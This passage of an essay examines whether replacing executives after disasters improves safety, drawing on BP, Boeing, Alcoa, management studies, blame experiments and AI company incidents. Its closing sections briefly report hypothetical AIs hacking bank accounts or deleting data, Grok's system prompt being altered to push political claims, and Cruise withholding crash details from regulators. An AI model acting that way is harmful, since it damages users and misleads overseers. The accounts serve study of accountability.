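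The crashes resulted from poor design and the blowout from poor manufacturing, so Calhoun did not simply repeat Muilenburg's mistake. But both failures could have the same origins. A history published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, says that Boeing's leaders spent more than $30 billion on share buybacks while the company was developing the MAX. Hopkins (2025), in *Boeing, the 737 MAX Crisis and Aviation Safety*, traces the crashes to a shift towards shareholder returns that began in the late twentieth century, well before Muilenburg was in charge. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Boeing's failures illustrate fundamental flaws in modern business values* (2025) says that Hopkins looks for social and political pressures on executives, and that the management ideas those pressures produced are probably present in most companies founded in the last 40 years.

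The succession was also a smaller change than it looked. Calhoun had been a Boeing director since 2009, so he was on the board that oversaw the MAX's development. A board that shares responsibility for a disaster also chooses the person meant to put things right, and it may well choose someone who sees the business as it does. If little changes afterwards, that may be because the board replaced one insider with another, and an outsider might have done more.

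### Values or structure

Ortberg came from outside Boeing. In early 2025, he announced five new values for the company: safety and quality, people focus, trust, ownership and innovation. They replaced the previous chief executive's principles. He told staff that culture change "starts with each of us".

In *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change*, Hopkins (2025) objects that Boeing is trying to change employees' values instead of its structures and working practices, which is Hopkins's usual complaint about culture campaigns. Hopkins also objects that Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, makes everyone responsible for the change, although only he has the power to bring most of it about. BP's example gives some reason to agree with Hopkins. Before the Gulf blowout, BP had 18 "group values", and Woudhuysen says only one mentioned safety.

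For a company that wants quality, Hopkins recommends having enough inspectors, making them answer to an executive in charge of quality instead of to local business managers, and rewarding good work. Hopkins's most detailed proposal is a system for reporting concerns:

- An employee who is worried about something reports it in writing, without having to decide whether it counts as an incident.
- The report goes automatically to the supervisor, a more senior manager and a central safety office whose head reports to the chief executive.
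- The supervisor has to tell the employee what will happen next, and everyone who received the report sees the reply.
- The safety office assesses the risk in every report and checks that managers deal with the serious ones.
- Every three months, each site gives a prize of a thousand dollars or more for the most useful report.

Boeing's employees had complained that their reports disappeared. Under this system a supervisor could still ignore a report, but two other offices would notice. The prize goes to the report that reveals the greatest danger, because paying for quantity would overwhelm the safety office with trivial reports. If BP had used such a system, the warnings from Texas City might have reached Browne without several layers of managers summarising them first. But an executive can still refuse to spend money on the problems a good system reveals.

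Hopkins would also have the company guarantee not to punish anyone who files a report or is mentioned in one. This goes further than Reason's just culture, which still lets a company discipline reckless people. The drawback is that a manager who knowingly released a defective aircraft would escape punishment once a colleague had reported it. Hopkins presumably thinks the extra reports justify this, but offers no figures from a company that has tried such a guarantee.

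Hopkins rejects the idea that better people will make Boeing safer, but says that its chief executive must start and champion the proposed changes to its structure. Replacing a chief executive might therefore achieve nothing by itself but still be necessary if the old one would not make those changes.

### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

O'Neill ran Alcoa for 13 years from the late 1980s and made safety the company's first priority. PSNet's *In Conversation With… Paul H. O'Neill, MPA* (2017) credits him with making Alcoa the safest workplace in the world. He set a goal of no injuries, and Occupational Health & Safety's *'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares* (2013) quotes him as saying "only leaders can set aspirational goals". When Alcoa's lawyers warned that displaying injured employees' names would encourage lawsuits, he offered to pay any damages personally, according to EHS Today's *NSC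 2013* (2013).

The usual measure of O'Neill's success is the lost-workday rate, the number of injuries per 100 workers each year that keep somebody off work. ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001) and a later statement by Alcoa help to fill in the years between the figures that O'Neill's admirers quote:

| Date | Lost-workday rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1987 | 1.86 | Occupational Health & Safety |
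| 1992 | about 0.8 | calculated from Alcoa's statement |
| End of O'Neill's tenure | 0.23 | EHS Today |
| February 2001 | 0.14 | ISHN |
| About 2003 | 0.121 | Alcoa |
| 2013 | 0.085 | EHS Today |

Alcoa was already much safer than most companies when O'Neill arrived. The average American injury rate was then 5.0, and Alcoa's was about 37% of that. By about 2003, the latest national figure was 1.8, and Alcoa's rate was about 7% of that. The two national figures may cover slightly different injuries, but Alcoa's improvement seems too large for the national trend to explain.

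The rate also kept falling after O'Neill left, but more slowly. It fell by about 17% a year between 1987 and early 2001, and by about 4% a year from then until 2013. This is consistent with O'Neill having built a system that outlasted him, and also with managers and engineers throughout Alcoa having made most of the improvements and carried on without him. Both could be true. EHS Journal's *New Research* reports a study in which chief executives affected injuries only indirectly, by influencing the senior managers who set an example for supervisors. Their contribution included investing in maintenance and training and giving safety staff more power.

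Money probably helped too. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) cites a case study of an Alcoa plant that had three fatal accidents between 1971 and 1988. Alcoa spent $4 million on safety improvements there in 1988 alone. A chief executive, unlike a plant's workers, can approve that kind of spending.

There are stronger doubts about what the rate measures, because it leaves out most diseases that develop slowly. Work at a smelter can damage people's lungs for years without causing a lost workday. Critical testimony held by the North Carolina General Assembly describes a 1996 memo about Alcoa's smelter at Badin that referred to "big time health issues", lung disease among workers and an ineffective programme for protecting their breathing. Federal inspection records collected in FastDOL's *Establishment profile* also include a worker's death in a natural gas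 explosion in December 1991, when the injury rate was falling fast.

Publishing the names of injured people might also have led some to keep quiet about minor injuries, especially when the chief executive had declared that the right number was zero. There is no direct evidence that this happened on a large scale. Broken bones and amputations are hard to hide, and a fall of around 90% would require an extraordinary amount of concealment. O'Neill's record is therefore good evidence that a determined chief executive can reduce ordinary injuries, but much weaker evidence about diseases and explosions.

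### Executives who move between companies

Case studies cannot separate a leader's effect from the company's, because each company has only one chief executive at a time. Economists address this by following executives who change jobs. If the same executive cuts costs unusually hard at two companies, the executive is probably the cause. If costs fall at every heavily indebted company, whoever runs it, debt is the better explanation.

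Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, applied this method to about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. They tracked slightly over 500 senior managers who had worked for at least three years at each of two or more of them, including 117 who were chief executive both times. Their model explains each company's policy in a given year roughly like this:

policy = company's usual level + effect of the year + company's current circumstances + manager's effect + unexplained remainder

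The manager's effect is whatever a manager brings to more than one company, after accounting for the other terms in the model. Adding it increased the share of variation explained by the model by an average of more than four percentage points, after correcting for the number of variables. Cost-cutting was among the policies on which managers differed most.

Bertrand and Schoar did not study safety, but their result bears on it because the Chemical Safety Board traced part of the danger at Texas City to cost cuts. If executives differ in how readily they cut costs, replacing one can change the conditions in which operators work. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, later found that managers also take with them a tendency to expose companies to swings in the wider market, though that risk is financial rather than physical.

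A manager's effect may also reflect the wishes of the board. Bertrand and Schoar point out that a board that wants to expand may hire someone known for buying companies. Similarly, a board that wants cuts can hire a known cost-cutter, who then cuts costs at one company after another because boards keep hiring him for that. Bertrand and Schoar argue that the manager is central to the change even if the board wanted it. But a board that hired a cost-cutter to make cuts must also answer for them.

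The same method gave a very different result in English hospitals. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, followed about 2,000 chief executives and other directors of National Health Service hospitals between 2000 and 2014. The directors had little detectable effect on measures including finances, clinical results and staff satisfaction, and those who did well at one hospital did no better than others at the next. Directors who were paid more at one hospital also tended to be paid more at the next, but higher pay was not associated with better performance.

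Janke and colleagues checked whether the best directors had gone to the worst hospitals, which would have hidden their talent, and found little sign of it. They think short tenures, averaging only 3.7 years, may partly explain why changing directors made little difference. The size and complexity of the hospitals may also have limited what any director could do. They contrast their result with a study in Chile, where performance improved after a reform brought in younger hospital chiefs with management training, mostly in place of doctors. The English reforms had mainly moved the same kind of people between hospitals. Changing the leader may therefore do more when the new one has different skills.

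Two newer studies link chief executives' backgrounds to workplace safety. Claims Journal's *CEOs Who Experience Natural Disasters Are More Likely to Lead Safer Workplaces* (2026) describes a study of more than 500 chief executives of large American companies from 2002 to 2011. The researchers worked out where each executive had lived between the ages of five and 15 and how much damage natural disasters had done there. Companies led by the 10% from the worst-hit places reported about 24% fewer injuries than comparable companies. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025), finds that workplaces are safer under chief executives with broad, transferable management skills, especially at companies that are short of funding or face strong competition.

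A chief executive's childhood experience of a flood is useful to study because the company's finances cannot have caused it. But boards do not choose chief executives at random. A cautious company may prefer a cautious person, and it would probably have had fewer injuries anyway. The 24% is therefore a clue that leaders' personal histories matter, not an estimate of what a board would gain by hiring someone who lived through a flood as a child.

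### How much of a leader's record is luck

Management researchers use a broader measure called the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in companies' profits that is associated with who is in charge. They account for the year, the industry and the company, then see how much more of the variation they can explain by adding the chief executive. Before 2014, most estimates were around 15%.

In 2014 Markus Fitza replaced the real profits of about 1,400 American companies with random numbers and recalculated how much of the variation their chief executives appeared to explain. The figure was 13.3%, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. Fitza concluded that only about 4 or 5 percentage points clearly exceeded what chance would produce.

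Random numbers produce an apparent effect because tenures are short. If a company has five chief executives in 20 years, some will get several good years by luck, and their averages will differ even if none of them affects the company's results. Fitza told Carrier Management (2015) that luck tends to even out over a long period, but that four years, the average tenure at the time, may not be long enough.

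Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, replied that Fitza had used the wrong statistic. Adding variables to a model never reduces how much variation it appears to explain, even when the variables are useless. Quigley and Graffin's sample had 20,348 yearly results from 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies. Fitting an average for each chief executive, when each company already had one, therefore added 2,228 averages to the model. With purely random profits, those extra averages should appear to explain 2,228 ÷ 20,347 of the variation, or 11.0%, which is what Quigley and Graffin found when they repeated the experiment.

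After a standard correction for the number of variables, the effect was 13.0% for real profits and zero for random ones. Quigley and Graffin then used multilevel modelling, which is designed for data in which years are grouped by chief executive and chief executives by company. This gave 21.8% for real profits and 0.1% for random ones.

They were right about the random numbers, but Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. Real luck often lasts. For example, a rival's scandal can raise a company's profits for several years, and if those years fall within one person's tenure, a statistical model will count the gain as that person's effect. According to FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, a much larger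 study in 2022 broadly confirmed a high estimate that Hambrick and Quigley had made with another method, but found that the company itself mattered more than they had thought. The high estimates are therefore unlikely to come from one odd sample, but they could still reflect lasting luck.

The argument concerns profits, but major accidents depend even more on luck over a four-year tenure. A company reports its profits every year, while most chief executives never have a major accident at their company. Anyone who judges them by whether one happened has much less information than either side in this dispute.

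### Debt, targets and share options

Injuries are more clearly linked to financial pressure than to executives' personalities. Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 American companies that owned them. Their main comparison used the 7,918 workplaces that appeared more than once, so that each could be compared with itself. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, about 22% of its assets, its injury rate the following year was 5.6% higher relative to the average. The rate of injuries serious enough to keep someone off work was 6.5% higher. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which suggests that injuries were not causing the debt.

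Companies in debt may differ in other ways, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence of cause. So they also looked at three events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the United States let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies with large debts about to fall due had trouble replacing them.
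- Changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

More cash generally went with fewer injuries, particularly at companies with large debts. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test involved only 19 oil companies and 150 workplaces, but the different events mostly affected different companies. Anyone who blames the results on bad managers would have to explain why injuries rose and fell with tax law and credit markets.

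These events support Dekker's view that executives work under pressure too, but not the conclusion that all the pressure is external. No chief executive caused the credit freeze, but executives and boards had decided how much to borrow and when to repay it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries also rise when a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain more control over it. The lenders may then be demanding cuts, and if so, they share responsibility with the people who took out the loan.

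More money does not always make work safer. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines rose when metal prices did. High prices make lost production more expensive, and safety often means stopping work. When a mine got more cash without that incentive to produce, injuries fell. The difference between having cash and having an incentive to produce matters at a refinery like Texas City, which was highly profitable but short of money for maintenance. An executive at a profitable site can afford safety but may feel more pressure to keep the site running.

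Some targets come from the stock market. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts, which are the most likely to have strained to do so, with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011, according to an article by the two researchers reposted by Metroforensics (2017). In their summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they report that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat forecasts. The injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts to discretionary spending, such as training and supervision.

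The comparison also weakens the excuse that the market left executives no choice. Some companies missed their forecasts and had fewer injuries, so missing a forecast was evidently possible, although a company that fell far short may have given up on the target for other reasons. The link between meeting forecasts and having more injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in American states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts. Executives apparently pay more attention to injuries when they would soon face consequences for them, and lawmakers can create such consequences without replacing any executives.

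Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety*, find fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. These companies are also more likely to put safety clauses in the chief executive's contract. Outside scrutiny seems to help, even if one particular number that analysts publish does harm.

Responsibility for pay terms is easier to assign, because a board approves them. Share options encourage risk because they reward an executive when the share price rises but cost the executive nothing when it falls. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak tested whether options also lead to mistakes, using data from 2004 to 2011 on 386 chief executives of American companies whose products the Food and Drug Administration regulates. Gilroy (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, reports that the larger the share of pay that came from options over two years, the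 more likely a product recall was the following year. According to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), moving from 25% options to 75% raised the probability of a recall by 35%, which would turn a 10% chance, for example, into 13.5%.

A recall is an imperfect sign of danger, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by pay alone, because options had little or no effect on founders and a weaker effect on long-serving chief executives. The effect of a contract therefore depended on both the board that wrote it and the executive who responded to it.

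### What happens after a dismissal

Boards seem to punish chief executives for dangerous products. According to *CEO turnover after product-harm crises* (2024), American companies are more likely to replace their chief executives after a recall, especially if the company started it early and offered customers extensive remedies. Those recalls may simply have involved the worst defects. But if boards punish early recalls more than late ones, they give chief executives a reason to delay recalls.

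Dismissing a chief executive can also affect other companies. Harbert College of Business' *Research* (2020) describes a study in which chief executives took fewer strategic risks after a competitor's chief executive lost their job. The researchers thought these executives were trying to protect their own positions. Whether that makes factories safer depends on what they think they might be dismissed for. They may spend more on maintenance if they fear losing their job over an explosion, but less if they fear losing it over poor quarterly results, and the evidence on profit forecasts suggests that spending less can lead to injuries.

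Neither study measured accidents after the new chief executive arrived, as a direct test of the bad-apple objection would have to. Such a test would be difficult because boards tend to dismiss people after unusually bad years, which are normally followed by better ones. In the hypothetical company from earlier, each of the five sites has a 1% chance of a major accident every year. If the board dismissed the chief executive after every accident, the successor would have a 95% chance of an accident-free first year, even without changing anything.

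Major accidents are also too rare to show the difference a successor makes. Suppose the old chief executive's maintenance cuts had raised the risk at each site to 1.5%, and the new one reversed them at once. Over a four-year tenure, the chance of at least one accident would fall from 26% to 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard test, a researcher would need about 430 companies where the successor reversed the cuts and another 430 where the cuts stayed. BP and Boeing provide only two successions, and people chose to write about them partly because a second accident followed.

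Researchers count injuries rather than disasters because there are enough injuries to analyse, but injuries may not move with the risk of a disaster. Roush, in *The Final Word*, a column about the paper industry, says that recent studies found little or no correlation between a mill's rate of recordable injuries and its rate of serious injuries and deaths. The same kind of rate had falsely reassured BP's executives. There is some evidence linking financial pressure to serious accidents, as Cohn and Wardlaw cite two older studies which found that airlines with lower profit margins were more likely to have them. There is no equally direct evidence about airlines that changed their chief executive.

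A board that wants to know whether a new chief executive has made a plant safer should therefore look at what has changed there, such as the share of safety-critical tasks finished on time, which fell at Texas City before the explosion. A successor who restores that share and keeps it high has probably reduced the danger, and the board can find that out within a year.

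## Experiments on how people blame leaders

Boards, courts and newspapers usually judge an executive after something has gone wrong, when they know the result but often know little about what the executive did. Psychologists study such judgments by changing one detail of a story, such as how it ended or when the leader took over, and asking people to rate the decision or the leader. If the ratings change while the leader's conduct stays the same, people are responding to something other than that conduct.

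### The same decision with a different ending

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

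Across seven pairs of cases like this, the average gap was 0.70 points. Hindsight bias cannot easily explain it, because the students knew the risk and did not have to guess how foreseeable the death was. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but on average they had still rated the successes higher.

In a later experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both. A red card won each of them $20. Half the cards in one deck were red, but nobody knew the proportion in the other, the "mystery" deck. In one version, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched. A black card suggested that the mystery deck had fewer red cards, so switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one. When the classmate drew red, switched anyway and won again, 13 students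 became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate drew black, switched and lost again, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Most students whose willingness changed favored the lucky decision maker over the better one. A board could make the same mistake about a chief executive who cut maintenance and had no accident.

The effect has held up well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. It was 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count, although that estimate is much less precise.

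Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people in the same situation would have chosen the operation, and the answers differed with the outcome. This is a problem for the substitution test, in which someone judges whether another competent person would have acted the same way. After a disaster, they may underestimate how many others would have done the same. Finding out what other companies actually did is safer.

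Judging by results is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and they remark that people seldom set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. In the earlier example, 53 of the 100 companies that cut maintenance had an accident, compared with 39 of the 100 that didn't cut it. Someone who knows only that a company had an accident should therefore think there is a 58% chance that its chief executive made the cut (53 out of 92), up from 50%. That is a good reason to start an inquiry, but not to dismiss anyone. Once the inquiry has established what the executive decided, what they knew and how large the risk was, the accident is no further evidence of whether the decision was reasonable.

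### Credit for results with many causes

In 1985 Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich introduced the phrase "romance of leadership". The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Romance of Leadership* (2007) defines it as a tendency to attribute a company's performance to its leaders and disregard other possible influences. According to Zemba, Young and Morris's summary in *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents* (2006), the tendency is stronger when results are extremely good or bad, because people then want an explanation more. If so, people will blame chief executives most for the worst disasters, whatever the executives did beforehand.

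In 1987 Meindl and Ehrlich reported that people thought better of a company when they read that its results came from its leadership than when they read that the same results had other causes. In *The Romance of Leadership*, Hammond, Schyns and colleagues (2021) ran four studies to check this and concluded that their results did not support it. The participants in the first study were MBA students at American universities. The researchers asked about the company's profitability, risk and overall performance, and in some versions whether participants would invest in it, work for it or buy from it.

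Their studies were about how people rate companies, not whom they blame for failures, so the broader idea could still be right. But that idea is hard to test, because nobody can say that people exaggerate a leader's influence without knowing how large it is. Researchers still disagree about its size, as the dispute over the "CEO effect" shows. Outcome bias is easier to demonstrate because the experimenter can keep the decision the same.

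### Knowing about a side effect

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story about a company chairman. A vice-president proposes a new programme that will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Other participants read a version in which the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent.

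When the side effect was harmful, 82% said the chairman had brought it about intentionally, compared with only 23% when it was beneficial. Knobe then tried a military story with 42 people, in which a lieutenant knowingly sends soldiers into the line of fire, or out of it, while caring only about capturing a hill. Here 77% said the harm was intentional, and 30% said the benefit was. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful leaders an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, but gave the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise.

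The difference between blame and praise is easy to defend, because people have a duty not to knowingly cause serious harm and earn little credit for a benefit they didn't care about. The chairman also did exactly what participants blamed him for. More strangely, participants' answers about what he intended depended on whether the effect was good or bad, although his stated aim was the same in both stories.

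Critics dispute how much this shows. Knobe, replying to Adams and Steadman, says that they accept his claim about how people ordinarily talk but question what follows from it. People may call an act intentional simply to condemn it. Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, object that Knobe interpreted the results using an abstract summary that differs significantly from the story participants read. In one version of the story, the vice-president says that the programme will raise profits "but" harm the environment, and in the other that it will raise profits "and" help the environment. The first remark sounds like a warning, and dismissing a warning, as the chairman does, is a good reason to blame someone.

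An inquiry into an executive should therefore be careful about calling harm intentional. The documents from Texas City show that BP's refining leaders had received warnings before they proposed the 2005 budget cut. Someone angry about the 15 deaths may say that the leaders harmed workers deliberately, but that anger is not evidence of their motives. The chairman in the story also knew for certain that harm would follow, whereas most executives accept only a chance of it.

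### Blaming a leader who arrived afterwards

In 1985 a Japanese airliner crashed, killing 520 people. Columbia Business School recounts that the airline's president, Yasumoto Takagi, apologised on television, bowed and resigned, then travelled around the country to apologise to victims' families. Investigators had not yet identified the cause. In 1996 a Japanese health minister apologised and accepted a 20% pay cut because the ministry's negligence had let HIV contaminate blood products, although the minister had joined the ministry long after the harm.

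Zemba and colleagues asked why people blame leaders who could not have caused an accident. They proposed that people first blame the organisation and then extend the blame to whoever currently represents it, which the researchers call "proxy logic". They expected this to be more common in East Asia, where earlier studies had found that people more readily see groups as causes.

Their first experiment used a postal survey of 325 adults in Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo. In the scenario, a shipping company employee who habitually speeds hits and injures someone. His manager retires just after the accident and is replaced. On a scale from 1 to 4, respondents rated the new manager's responsibility at about 1.5 if the employee had been driving on his day off and 2.06 if he had been at work. The company's rating rose much more, from below 2 to 3.52, and this increase statistically accounted for the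 increase in the new manager's rating.

The second experiment compared 56 students at Stanford with 60 at Gakushuin University in Japan. In the scenario, a school cook forgets to refrigerate some eggs and a pupil gets food poisoning. The Japanese students gave some responsibility even to a principal who they knew had joined the school after the incident and could have done nothing. They rated that principal's responsibility at 2.16 out of 4, while the Americans rated it at 1.29. For a principal who had run the school for five years, the ratings were 3.00 and 2.17. Both groups blamed a principal who could have prevented the harm more than one who couldn't, and both blamed the cook most.

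In the third experiment, two lakeside factories release wastes that are harmless separately but poisonous when mixed. Not even the most advanced science could have predicted this. The same two people run the factories' parent companies throughout, but in one version the companies merge before anyone discovers the harm. There were 81 students from each country, who rated the chief executives' responsibility from 0 to 10:

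| Who owned the factories | American students | Japanese students |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate companies | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Two companies that later merged | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| One company throughout | 7.2 | 8.2 |

The Japanese students, unlike the Americans, treated the heads of the merged company like people who had always run both factories. Asian American students gave these heads 6.1 and European Americans gave them 3.9. This suggests that national laws don't fully explain the difference, but each average came from roughly ten people. The American averages are also surprisingly high, at roughly 5 to 7 out of 10 for a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

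This doesn't show that the respondents were confused, because they may have thought that whoever leads an organisation must answer for it, which is a defensible rule. A court applied a similar rule to a company when it fined Network Rail for Railtrack's failings. Zemba and colleagues asked only how "responsible" each person was and treated responsibility and blame as the same thing, so the ratings don't distinguish a belief in this rule from a belief that the leader was at fault.

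In the Kashiwa survey, people who held the new manager more responsible were more likely to want him to apologize and to pay a fine or lose some pay, but no more likely to say that he should improve training or monitoring. An apology fits a duty to answer for the company, but a fine is harder to justify for someone who did nothing wrong. Zemba and colleagues say, however, that the East Asian public interprets a voluntary pay cut as the company accepting responsibility, while Americans would take it as a sign that the manager had caused the harm. A resignation can therefore mean different things to different people, and it is weak evidence of fault unless somebody explains what the leader did.

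Proxy blame also differs from the bad-apple theory because someone who holds the new principal responsible for the food poisoning need not think that the school is basically safe or that replacing the principal will make it safer. The danger is that the principal resigns and the school still leaves eggs out of the refrigerator. Better penalties for organisations might reduce the demand for resignations, because Zemba found in another study that blame spread from the organisation to an innocent manager when the organisation was difficult to punish directly, but not when it was easy to punish.

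### When an AI system does the harm

People can also blame an AI system, although it cannot resign or pay compensation. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Their blame ratings depended on what each party had done. When the user had asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user had told it to break into the accounts, the AI's rating fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87.

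A further experiment with 159 people added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions, and its ratings for cause and blame did not differ significantly. If the public thinks this way, a company gains little by skipping tests that might reveal problems with its product. However, the user had asked for a crime only in the version where the developer ignored its tests, which makes the versions harder to compare. Adding the developer also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

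In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign blame when they learn that an AI cannot legally bear it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as one in which an AI deletes important business data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it, then had to divide it again without the AI. About 36% had at first given the AI some fault in at least one case.

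Suppose a juror assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then divides it again without the AI. If the company answers for its AI, its share should rise to 55%. One juror with these figures did raise it to 55%. Another raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and cut the company to 30%. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or user. Part of this is arithmetic, because the remaining shares must add up to 100%. But when Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that by scaling up everyone's original share, the victim or user still gained in 26 of 95 judgments.

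This matters to victims, because under many American rules their own share of the fault reduces their compensation. It also means a company may escape some blame by presenting its AI as an independent actor, although three-quarters of the judgments gave the AI no fault. Both experiments treated the company as a single party and did not ask about its executives, so they do not show whether people who blame an AI company would also blame its chief executive, or would first want to know what that person had decided.

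An executive might also claim to have followed an AI's advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compared people who acted selfishly on an AI's advice with people who did so on a human's. Participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, but they punished decision makers no less for following the human than for following the AI. If the same is true of business decisions, an executive who blames an AI's advice should expect no more leniency than one who blames a human adviser.

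## Who was held responsible after AI company incidents

In these experiments, participants could blame only the parties the researchers listed. After a real incident, prosecutors, investigators and the company itself decide whose conduct to examine. The level at which responsibility was assigned differed across four incidents at companies that build AI. Arizona prosecutors charged an Uber test driver, xAI blamed an unnamed employee, Cruise replaced its leaders, and California is suing OpenAI as a company.

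### Uber's safety driver

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but was streaming a television programme on a phone. A county prosecutor said in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

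The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised the safety culture of Uber's self-driving division and specific decisions behind the crash. The software detected something in the road 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified it as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors seldom reviewed the camera footage that would have shown a driver looking at a phone.

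Vasquez had no authority over any of this, but chose to watch a programme at work. Many safety drivers would have kept their eyes on the road that night. Over thousands of hours, though, people who supervise a machine that seldom needs them tend to pay less attention. Some driver was likely to look away eventually, and a second person in the car might have noticed. Prosecutors could reasonably charge Vasquez, but the charge did not address the use of one-person crews.

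After the self-driving car crash, Uber suspended testing for nine months, then resumed with two people in each car, the Volvo's braking system switched on and closer monitoring of drivers. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving division at the time of the crash, was still running it when Uber agreed to sell it in December 2020. The managers who had accepted the risk were evidently able to reduce it. That undermines both the excuse that they had no choice and the idea that nothing improves until the people in charge leave.

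### xAI's unauthorised change

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day xAI reported an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each question. The company said the change broke its policies and got around its review process. It did not say who made the change or what happened to them.

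xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after users found that the prompt instructed Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed a recruit from OpenAI, saying the person had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. This is very close to the bad-apple theory. But if two people could make such changes within three months, a third probably could too, and only managers could decide who could edit the prompt and who had to approve edits.

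xAI did change that in May. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees altering them without review and to set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler. This time xAI blamed a faulty update and did not call it unauthorised, so either the new checks missed the update or somebody approved it.

Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, which led to suspicion about where the May change came from. xAI published nothing that would let outsiders check its account. A company that blames an unnamed employee protects that person from public anger, which Dekker would welcome, but also hides how senior the person was.

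### Cruise's executives

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misidentified the type of collision, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. When Cruise met regulators the next day, its staff played a video but did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information.

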